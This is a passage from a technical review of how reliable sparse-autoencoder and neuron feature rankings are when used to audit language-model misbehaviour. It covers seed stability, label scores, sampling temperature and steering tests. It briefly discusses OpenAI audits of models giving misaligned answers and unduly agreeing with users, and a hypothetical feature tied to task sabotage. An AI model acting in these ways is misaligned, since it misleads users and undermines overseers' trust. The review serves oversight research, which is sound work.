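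Wu and colleagues found a less complete separation in a set of small models that other researchers had trained on code. They studied how each model chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The average index between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.38 across models. Random sets of the same size would score about 0.03, so the circuits overlapped substantially, but most of each circuit was specific to its template.

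In one example, Wu and colleagues tested a circuit found for one verb prompt on another. After "The teachers the parent", the full model preferred the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability. When they kept only the circuit they had found for "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model preferred the wrong form by 0.22. They describe this circuit as pushing the output in the opposite direction, but the result may not show that. They held everything outside the circuit at its values on a contrasting prompt, which they had chosen to favour the wrong form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also have left the model preferring the wrong form. Still, a circuit that worked well for one prompt failed on another prompt in the same task.

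The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues combined each connection's scores over a whole dataset and compared the resulting circuits across datasets. If every dataset mixes the same templates in roughly the same proportions, the averages change little from one dataset to the next, even if no single prompt uses the circuit derived from them.

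Suppose an audit draws its prompts equally from two templates. Feature P scores 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, Q scores 0 and 1, and R scores 0.45 on both. P and Q each average 0.5, so they rank above R, and any large enough sample from this mixture will give the same top two. Yet no prompt depends on both P and Q. If another auditor draws 60% of the prompts from the first template, P averages 0.6, R 0.45 and Q 0.4, so R replaces Q in the top two even though the model hasn't changed. Ranking the features separately for each template would show that the scores of P and Q depend on the template, which a single average hides.

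Conductance solves only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, kept the templates separate, and compared conductance with integrated gradients on four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits that conductance selected overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more, but they were not consistently better at reproducing the models' behaviour.

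A better formula removes some of the error in the scores, so noise affects the selection less. But it can't make two templates share a circuit if the model handles them differently, and Wu and colleagues used conductance itself to find the differences between templates. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to have few non-zero weights, which makes circuits smaller, and found that these models still used different circuits for different templates.

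### Tests on features

Both studies rank connections between components such as attention heads. Applying their results to learned features is a reasonable inference, because a feature audit also estimates an effect on each prompt, averages the estimates, and cuts off the list. But feature rankings could be more or less stable than connection rankings. They could be less stable because a dictionary of two million features has far more candidates near the cutoff than GPT-2 small has connections. But a feature that responds to a concept in any wording might be more stable than a connection.

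The most direct test is in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026). The researchers asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, questions such as "what fascinates you?", and most of its answers used words like "consciousness" and "existence". They ranked features by how much more active each was in those answers than in the remaining answers and in replies to practical requests, such as recipes. When they resampled the data 500 times, the features they had singled out for study were in the top 50 every time.

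That is much better than the figures for circuits, but the test was easier. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked by activity, which involves no gradient estimates, and used almost 4,000 completions, compared with 70 for Dupre la Tour and Mossing. This result also concerns a few chosen features and does not establish how much of the top 50 stayed the same.

The best evidence that attribution rankings are stable comes from a second audit by Dupre la Tour and Mossing, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, with 148 new pairs of answers. Out of two million features, the same one came first in both audits, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how many of the other 99 features the two lists shared, or how much of either list would have survived a new sample of pairs.

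*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) also tests rewording. It selects features for five personality traits using 500 pairs of texts per trait, then repeats the process after a language model has paraphrased every pair. All five features still met the selection criteria, though some did so narrowly. The extraversion feature fired on 446 texts that expressed the trait and 148 that did not, a difference of 298 against a required minimum of 80. For openness the difference was 95. These results don't show that the features kept their ranks, because other features may now exceed the minimum by more.

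TopK sparse autoencoders have an additional source of instability because they keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token and set the rest to zero. According to *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), rare features often sit close to this cutoff, so a paraphrase can switch them off. Suppose the autoencoder keeps 50 features and a paraphrase replaces one of them. The Jaccard index between the two active sets is still 49/51, or 0.96, but if the auditor is following the replaced feature, its activity has dropped to zero. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of any particular feature's reliability. In the paper, training the autoencoder to preserve the order of features around the cutoff made rare features more reliable, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

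### What temperature changes

When a language model writes, its last layer gives every possible next token a number, z. The sampling temperature T controls how the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling temperature affects a ranking by changing which texts the auditor collects. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out, but this happens after the model has computed its activations. If an auditor runs a fixed text through the model, every feature therefore has the same activity at any temperature. The attribution scores are also the same, as long as the auditor computes the loss from the unadjusted probabilities.

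A change in temperature can be enough to change the order. For example, a model's misaligned answers might come in two types, X (openly hostile) and Y (polite but harmful), with 40% of them type X at temperature 1. Feature A scores 1.0 on X and 0 on Y, while feature B scores 0.2 on X and 0.5 on Y. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, so the share of X falls to 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.31. A's average score then drops from 0.40 to 0.31, while B's rises from 0.38 to 0.41, which puts B ahead.

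| Temperature | Share of type X | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

A leads at temperature 1 and B leads at 0.5. The order switches at a temperature of about 0.86, where the share of X is 0.385. This calculation treats the choice between X and Y as a choice between two tokens. In a longer answer, temperature affects the choice of every token, and the result also depends on how many different wordings each type has. An auditor would therefore have to measure the shift.

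Other sampling settings can remove a behaviour from the data altogether. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set a common option called top-p to 0.95, so the model picks each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If a behaviour can begin only with a token outside that set, it never appears in the sample.

Pairing solves one of these problems, because the auditor then compares equal numbers of misaligned and acceptable answers at any temperature. But neither pairing nor using on-policy completions (those the audited model wrote itself) controls the mix of X and Y among the misaligned answers, so A and B could swap places in the ranking even in a perfectly paired sample.

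Temperature also affects which prompts yield pairs. Suppose the model misbehaves on a prompt 10% of the time at temperature 1, and the auditor samples ten answers. The chance of getting at least one answer of each kind is about 65%. At temperature 0.5, under the same simplification as before, the model misbehaves only 1.2% of the time, and the chance of a pair falls to about 12%. A low temperature therefore tends to exclude prompts on which misbehaviour is rare.

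In the extreme case of greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer to a prompt every time. No prompt can yield both an acceptable and a misaligned answer. To build paired completions for a system that runs this way, the auditor has to sample at a higher temperature, and at least one answer in each pair will be one the deployed system would not have given.

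This work leaves open how much temperature reorders a real feature ranking. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sampled the completions for their ranking at temperature 0.9 and rechecked their steering results at 0.01. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report a temperature. An auditor could measure the effect by sampling completions at two temperatures and comparing the top features. Comparing two samples at the same temperature would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

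### Stable rankings can still be wrong

Resampling measures noise, but it can't detect an error that appears in every sample. If the misaligned answers in a dataset are nearly always longer than the acceptable ones, a feature that tracks length may rank near the top in every resample.

Probe prompting, a method for labelling features automatically, shows the appeal and limits of stability as evidence. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start with a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a graph of the features that influenced the model's answer. A language model writes four or five related prompts, and the pipeline records where each feature fires most strongly in each prompt. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas", while one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" gets the label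 "Say (Austin)". The pipeline groups features with the same role and label, and drops any feature whose role or label holds on fewer than 60% of the prompts.

When Birardi first presented the method, the evidence for the labels included stability across prompts but no interventions. 25 of 39 features carried over when the prompt changed from Dallas to Oakland. Carrying over isn't always a good sign, because a feature that promotes "Austin" should disappear when the answer is Sacramento, while a feature for the word "is" should appear on both prompts. An auditor who kept only the most stable features would keep the "is" feature and discard the "Austin" feature, which is more useful for explaining why the model answered "Austin".

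Birardi and Paulo later tested the groups causally on Gemma 2 2B. They suppressed the features for one US state and its capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the new capital. It did for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs. Steering random features, matched in number and layer, worked for 0.7% of pairs, and steering the features with the highest influence scores worked for 4.2%. These are best-case rates, because they searched for a good steering strength in all three conditions and, for the labelled groups, also tried several combinations for each pair.

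The same test succeeded for 77.8% of pairs when the task was to name a book's author, 41.7% for a company's founder, and 18.9% for a painter's first name. The pipeline applied the same stability filter in all four domains, so passing the filter did not indicate which groups would control the answer.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar gap with one of their stable features in Qwen. They had labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". When they amplified the feature, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, though it should have risen if the feature simply produced disclaimers. The model also began to write about contemplation and introspection, often repetitively. The bootstrap had established only that the feature reliably accompanied a certain kind of answer,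 so steering was needed to find its effect on disclaimers.

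## Would another dictionary or labelling run give the same top features?

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled their texts 500 times, but looked up the features in the same dictionary each time. An auditor who trained a new dictionary on the same model would choose from a different list of features. If "feature 17,491" is a top feature in the first audit, the second auditor can't look up that number in the new dictionary, because it only records a position in the old one. Shuffling the positions would change the numbers without changing how the dictionary rebuilds activations. The second dictionary also might not contain the same feature under any number, which is a harder problem than the mismatched numbering.

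### Two dictionaries from the same activations

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Many sets of directions can rebuild the activations about equally well, and the starting weights influence which set training reaches.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

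Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.10. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had better labels on average, but a convincing label doesn't show that another dictionary would contain the feature.

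Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features fired per token, and rose with longer training. Older designs that penalise total activity overlapped more than TopK autoencoders. The dictionary in OpenAI's emergent-misalignment audit had about two million features, far more than any they compared. The trend with size is a reason to retrain such a dictionary with a second seed, but it is too indirect to predict how much the two would overlap.

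### Which features come back

An audit's top features are not a random sample of the dictionary, so they might recur more often than the average feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at features individually. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated a reappearance rate for each feature in a chosen dictionary:

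reappearance rate = (number of other dictionaries with a feature at similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75, well above the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Both teams report that pairing features one-to-one gives much the same result as taking each feature's nearest neighbour, so the difference more likely comes from the models, layers and dictionary sizes than from the matching method. Few features were near the average, since most recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

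Gerasimov and colleagues called features with rates of at least 95% stable and those with rates of at most 5% unstable. They removed features of each kind from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Stable features fired about 2.4 times as often, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features worsened predictions much less, even though it eliminated more firings overall.

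The labels differed too. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

These results suggest that a feature with a large effect is likely to recur, but the damage was averaged over general text. A feature that fires only when a model is about to sabotage a task could matter a lot to an auditor yet barely change that average. An unstable feature in an audit's top 100 is therefore suspect, but the auditor can ablate it on the audited prompts before discarding it.

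### Same space, different axes

A second dictionary can also represent the same information with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together occupied a similar subspace (a set of dimensions within the activations) in every dictionary. They argue that different random seeds often produce different axes for the same subspace.

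Three dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose dictionary A has three features along perpendicular axes, and dictionary B has three features with these coordinates:

- (2, 2, −1)/3
- (−1, 2, 2)/3
- (2, −1, 2)/3

B's features are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space as A's. But the similarity between any feature in A and any feature in B is either 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair reaches 0.7 and the dictionaries share no features under the matching rule.

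The choice of axes also changes the ranking. Suppose an activation vector is 3 units above its average along the first axis, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit in that direction. The attribution formula of Dupre la Tour and Mossing gives:

| Dictionary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 3 |

If an unrelated feature scores 2 in both dictionaries, it ranks second in A and first in B, although the model is the same. The total for the three features doesn't change, so a claim about the group holds in both dictionaries. In real dictionaries, the features are not all perpendicular, so the totals may not match exactly.

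The subspaces in the GPT-2 study are also too large to explain a particular behaviour. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, and the stable ones about 80%. The study did not test whether the few directions behind one behaviour recur as a group, which an auditor would want to know.

### A score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want researchers to report a dictionary's consistency across seeds alongside its reconstruction quality and sparsity. Their measure pairs the n features of two dictionaries one-to-one and averages the similarities, ignoring sign:

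PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cosine similarity| over all pairings

A score of 1 means the dictionaries contain the same directions, though possibly in a different order. Song and colleagues argue that consistent features would let researchers replicate each other's findings and reuse labels instead of generating new ones for every dictionary. Consistency would also give outsiders some reason to trust features learned from private data.

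Song et al. are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose, reporting an average match score of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders trained on language-model activations. Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Suppose three-quarters of the features match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35. The average is 0.80, but a quarter of the features are effectively missing from the other dictionary. An auditor who reports ten features therefore needs the reappearance rates of those ten as well as the dictionary's average.

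Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Only one dictionary fits the data, up to the order and scale of its features, if every activation vector is an exact combination of k features, no two such combinations produce the same vector, and the data cover enough combinations. In a test with 16 invented features, three active at a time, TopK autoencoders recovered the true features with a score of 0.97, while the standard design scored 0.63.

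Real dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions. They leave reconstruction errors, and nobody knows the true number of features. If k features are active at once, the theorem's guarantee also requires k × N² examples, where N is the number of possible k-feature combinations. For a dictionary like those in the GPT-2 study, with 64 of 16,384 features active, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough, since the test with invented features succeeded with 50,000 examples where the theorem requires about 940,000. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model's dictionary will be consistent, so researchers have to measure its consistency.

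### The labels vary too

Even with a fixed dictionary, a new labelling run can change which features appear to have good explanations. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested about 250 features at a time from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. One language model labelled each feature from sample passages, and another scored the label in four ways:

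- **Detection** asks the scorer to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.
- **Simulation** asks it to predict the feature's activity on every token.
- **Fuzzing** asks whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature's strongest activity is confined to the labelled concept.

The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

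ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. An ICC of 0.75 or more is counted as good.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
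|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference to these two scores, but drawing new passages from the same source changed their order almost completely. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, with an ICC of about 0.25. For simulation on Pythia, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Across all four methods and both models, the labelling choices together mattered more than the autoencoder's design.

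The average score can stay stable while the top features change. Mean detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. But the ten best-labelled features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, whether they were ranked by detection, simulation or purity. Two random sets of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average.

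Some of the instability may be legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found similar instability between two general collections of web text. A low ICC can also mean that the features were about equally easy to label, so that even small errors would reorder them. The labels stayed similar in meaning by automatic measures, so the study is stronger evidence against the scores than against the labels.

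None of this changes an attribution ranking, because an auditor computes the ranking before anyone writes a label. But it does matter when an audit drops features whose labels score badly, because a second run may drop different ones. Averaging over several samples of passages would help. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, raising the reliability of detection to 0.75 would take about 14 samples for Pythia and 40 for Apertus.

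### Neurons as the alternative

An auditor can avoid the seed problem by ranking the model's own neurons. Everyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B gets the same neurons, numbered the same way, and nobody has to train a dictionary. Researchers moved away from neurons because they seemed unreadable, but several teams argued in 2026 that the move was a mistake.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the units by attribution, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their averages. About 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb, and circuits of neurons were as small and accurate as circuits of features. Earlier comparisons had often used the combined output of a layer's neurons, and measuring each neuron's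 activity before they were combined made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also had to replace integrated gradients with another attribution method to close the remaining gap, so how neurons compare with features depends partly on the attribution method.

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Without that shared word, the two triggers look unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at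 once. In a companion piece, they report that neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours.

The AI company Goodfire makes a broader case. In preliminary checks on the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. He calls his account a working hypothesis and says the number depends on how broadly one defines "one thing". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that runs only some groups of neurons, called experts, on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random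 text.

The sparsity result came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% extra loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because preserving every prediction takes more of the network than preserving one grammatical choice. An audit of "misaligned answers" probably falls between these two tasks, and nobody knows how many neurons it would have to list.

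The choice of texts also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the results hold for jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This question is serious for audits because they often concern unusual prompts. According to a newsroomamerica.com article (2026) summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work behind these results interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If a behaviour depends on a combination, a list of single neurons may not reveal it.

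Using neurons instead of dictionary features therefore solves the numbering problem and part of the reproducibility problem. Neurons still need labels, and their ranking still depends on the prompts and the attribution formula.

### What another auditor can reuse

Auditors who keep using dictionaries can publish each reported feature's direction as well as its number. A second auditor can then search another dictionary for the nearest feature and report the similarity. If no feature reaches a similarity of 0.7, the direction may still lie in the span of several of the second dictionary's top features, as in the example with three axes. In that case, the finding applies to the second dictionary as a claim about a group of features.

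Claims about proportions and averages are also more likely to replicate with another dictionary than claims about single features. In the GPT-2 study, the effective dimension of the unstable features stayed between 59% and 65% of the full space across all 96 seeds, although the features differed each time. An audit could report the share of its top 100 features that produce hostile text when amplified, and another team could check that share with its own dictionary.

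Researchers can also make the dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and used those with the highest reappearance rates to initialize a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Some of its features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that the unstable directions are somewhat useful.

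The same feature ranked first out of two million in both OpenAI audits, one of misaligned answers and the other of undue agreement with users. Both rankings used the same dictionary, so their agreement shows that the feature matters for both behaviours, but not that a dictionary trained from a different seed would contain it.

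## Are top-ranked features causes of the behaviour?

The feature that ranked first in both OpenAI audits might have accompanied the bad answers without causing them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this by steering with every feature on their lists, and many of the features changed the models' behaviour. This is the strongest evidence that top-ranked features can be causes. Tests on smaller models have given weaker results. In one of them, a feature ranked first because of a single word in the prompts, and removing the feature fixed nothing.

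### OpenAI's two case studies

In their studies of misaligned answers and of undue agreement with users, the researchers compared two lists of 100 features. They took the first list from the attribution differences between paired bad and acceptable answers. The second contained the features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one.

The researchers steered with a feature either by subtracting it from the misbehaving model, to see whether the behaviour became rarer, or by adding it to the well-behaved model, to see whether the behaviour appeared. Pushing a model in any direction can disturb its behaviour, so they also steered with random features and marked the range of effects these typically had.

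In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the models towards or away from the behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The "provocative" feature ranked first on both attribution lists and had the largest effect of any feature on either list when the researchers added it to the well-behaved model. It raised misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable agreement by 40% in the second. These are presumably percentage points, since the well-behaved model in the first study showed no misalignment to begin with.

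One list uses attribution in a single model, though, while the other uses activity in two models, so the advantage might come partly from comparing answers to the same prompts rather than from attribution. Ranking the same pairs of answers by activity would separate the two explanations. The auditor would have to measure activity in the answers, since it is identical in the shared prompt.

Steering is also an inexact test of attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributed to answers the misbehaving model had already given. Adding the feature to another model shows only that it can produce such behaviour in that model. Subtracting it from the misbehaving model is a closer test, and the attribution list did better on that too.

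### Agreement between methods

Xie and Al-Moubayed found that a high rank under several scoring methods is poor evidence that a feature causes the behaviour, though an auditor without time for interventions might rely on it. They trained a small neural network to tell positive from negative film reviews using the features of GPT-2 small, then scored 116 features by SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times activity. The rank correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

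They then steered GPT-2 with each feature and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The size of a feature's SHAP score had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of this effect, so one ranking accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other. Integrated gradients did equally well and gradient times activity did slightly worse. For a linear classifier, on which the three methods give identical scores, the correlation was 0.26. None of the methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful", with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03.

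The design explains part of this, because the scores described the classifier but the steering changed GPT-2. A classifier can use any feature that accompanies positive reviews, even one that has no effect on GPT-2's next-word predictions. In that case, three methods that describe the classifier correctly will agree with each other and still be wrong about GPT-2.

Sampling noise also made the directions unreliable. With the linear classifier, a feature's average score equals its weight times the difference between its average activity in 2,000 test reviews and in 100 baseline reviews. Both samples came from the same collection, so this difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly arbitrary. The weights alone predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. An audit that contrasts misaligned with acceptable answers doesn't have this problem, so the near-zero correlations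 may not apply to it.

### Features that are switched off

Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, and this can make one ranking look better than another. Suppose features P, Q, R and S have average scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 over many texts. In the text used for the test, P and Q are inactive. Ablating R changes the output by 0.3, and ablating S changes it by 0.1. The rank correlation between scores and effects is −0.74 over all four features. Over the two active features it is 1, because the scores put R and S in the right order.

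Xie and Al-Moubayed found a milder version of this in 100 reviews. They compared scores computed on a single review with scores averaged over 2,000 reviews, and checked how well the size of each score predicted the size of the ablation effect in that review:

| Features tested | Classifier | Scores from that review | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Linear | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| All candidates | Neural network | 0.35 | −0.22 |
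| Active features only | Linear | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Active features only | Neural network | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The scores from the review itself looked far better than the averages until the researchers removed the inactive features. The averages then did at least as well, so most of the scores' apparent advantage came from separating active features from inactive ones.

Attribution scores can also miss relevant features when a behaviour results from something missing, because those features may be silent. Xie and Al-Moubayed appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence in one test, and deleted the only emotional word from a sentence in another. They checked whether SHAP scores could distinguish the features whose activity had changed from others picked at random. Given one feature of each kind, the changed feature had the higher score 79.2% of the time after an insertion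 but only 52.0% after a deletion, where guessing would give 50%.

They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Word position may also matter, because they read the features at the last token, and the inserted word always came just before the full stop, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The test therefore doesn't establish that attribution generally misses absences. There is still reason to expect it to miss some, because a feature that has become inactive has little activity left to score. An audit could miss features like the helpful-assistant ones in OpenAI's earlier work, whose activity had dropped in the misaligned models.

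### How one word produced a ranking

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited GPT-2 small on the names task, in which the model must name the person receiving something. They used a program to write 300 prompts by combining names, places, four sentence patterns and eight objects, such as "a drink", "the ball" and "the keys". GPT-2 gave the right name on 239 and failed on 61. The researchers averaged each feature's activity over the last three tokens and ranked the 24,576 features of one dictionary by Cohen's d between failures and successes.

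Feature 17,491 ranked first, with a d of 2.93. Researchers usually consider a d of 0.8 large. The feature's average activity was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label was "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts". These results suggested an appealing explanation, that GPT-2 represented the keys in the sentence as encryption keys and failed to track the names.

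The word "keys" is enough to explain the ranking, without assuming that the feature causes the failures. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, and inactive on almost all prompts without "the keys".

These counts are enough to calculate the score of an imaginary feature that is 1 when the prompt contains "keys" and 0 otherwise. Its average would be 42/61, or 0.689, on failures and 3/239, or 0.013, on successes. With a pooled standard deviation of 0.232, its score would be:

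d = (0.689 − 0.013) / 0.232 = 2.91

That is almost exactly the score of feature 17,491, so its rank reflects little more than that GPT-2 usually failed on prompts with "keys". The published averages also imply that, among the "keys" prompts, the feature's activity was about 14.9 when GPT-2 failed and 14.5 when it succeeded. This comparison is weak because GPT-2 succeeded on only three of those prompts, but it doesn't support the encryption explanation.

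Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% that GPT-2 achieved on the other prompts. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

The researchers ablated only the top-ranked feature, so several features may still have caused the failures together. The other nine features in the top ten had d values between 2.66 and 2.90 and similarly lopsided averages, so they probably responded to the same word.

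Near-duplicates would also explain why the top feature changed when the prompts were redrawn. Over five draws, including the original, GPT-2 failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the "keys" prompts, but feature 17,491 came first only once. The three features that led the other four draws had all been in the original top five. Much the same group ranked highest each time, and small differences decided which feature came first.

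The features did not improve predictions of failure either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured how often a classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A classifier that used only feature 17,491 did so 83.9% of the time, while the word "keys" alone would give 83.8%. The top 100 features reached 92.7%, compared with 92.9% for the model's 768 raw activations.

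When the researchers removed the "keys" prompts and repeated the analysis, the number of features with a statistically significant difference fell from 146 to five. Some of that drop comes from having only 19 failures left to analyse.

The audit found a real weakness in GPT-2, but sorting the 300 results by object would have revealed it without using any features. The audit ranked features by activity alone, so the ranking's failure isn't evidence against attribution.

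### Features for "reasoning"

Ma and colleagues' top-100 lists, which came from contrasting written-out reasoning with ordinary web text, had a similar weakness. For 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they found the words and short phrases that most activated each listed feature, then inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. This made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active.

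That range includes shifts as small as d = 0.2. In the 14 combinations that the researchers report in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features had a large shift. They tried several ways of inserting the words and counted each feature's strongest response, which raises the figures somewhat.

For up to 20 features per combination that did not respond to inserted words, the researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected and write counterexamples. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that pushed the feature above half its maximum activity on the reasoning texts. Others were paraphrases that kept the reasoning but brought the feature below 5% of that maximum. Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features. Many fired on openers such as "Let's break down" or on common textbook phrases such as "We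 are given".

This standard is strict, because a feature could play some part in reasoning and still fire on a stock opener or miss a paraphrase. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single feature could pass. But an auditor who labelled the top features on these lists "reasoning" would mostly have been mislabelling features that respond to phrasing.

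Inserting words and paraphrasing show what makes a feature fire, which is a different matter from what the feature does to the output. The only test of effects was small. The researchers amplified three top features, one at a time, in Gemma 3 12B and measured its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
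| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Steering with two of the features brought the model below that, probably because steering that strong stopped it from giving usable answers. The features did affect the model, but not in the way their selection would suggest.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a less destructive mismatch in Gemma 2 2B. When they amplified a feature with the same "AI self-disclaimer" label as the one in Qwen, the model wrote in a collective "we" voice.

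### Features with a known meaning

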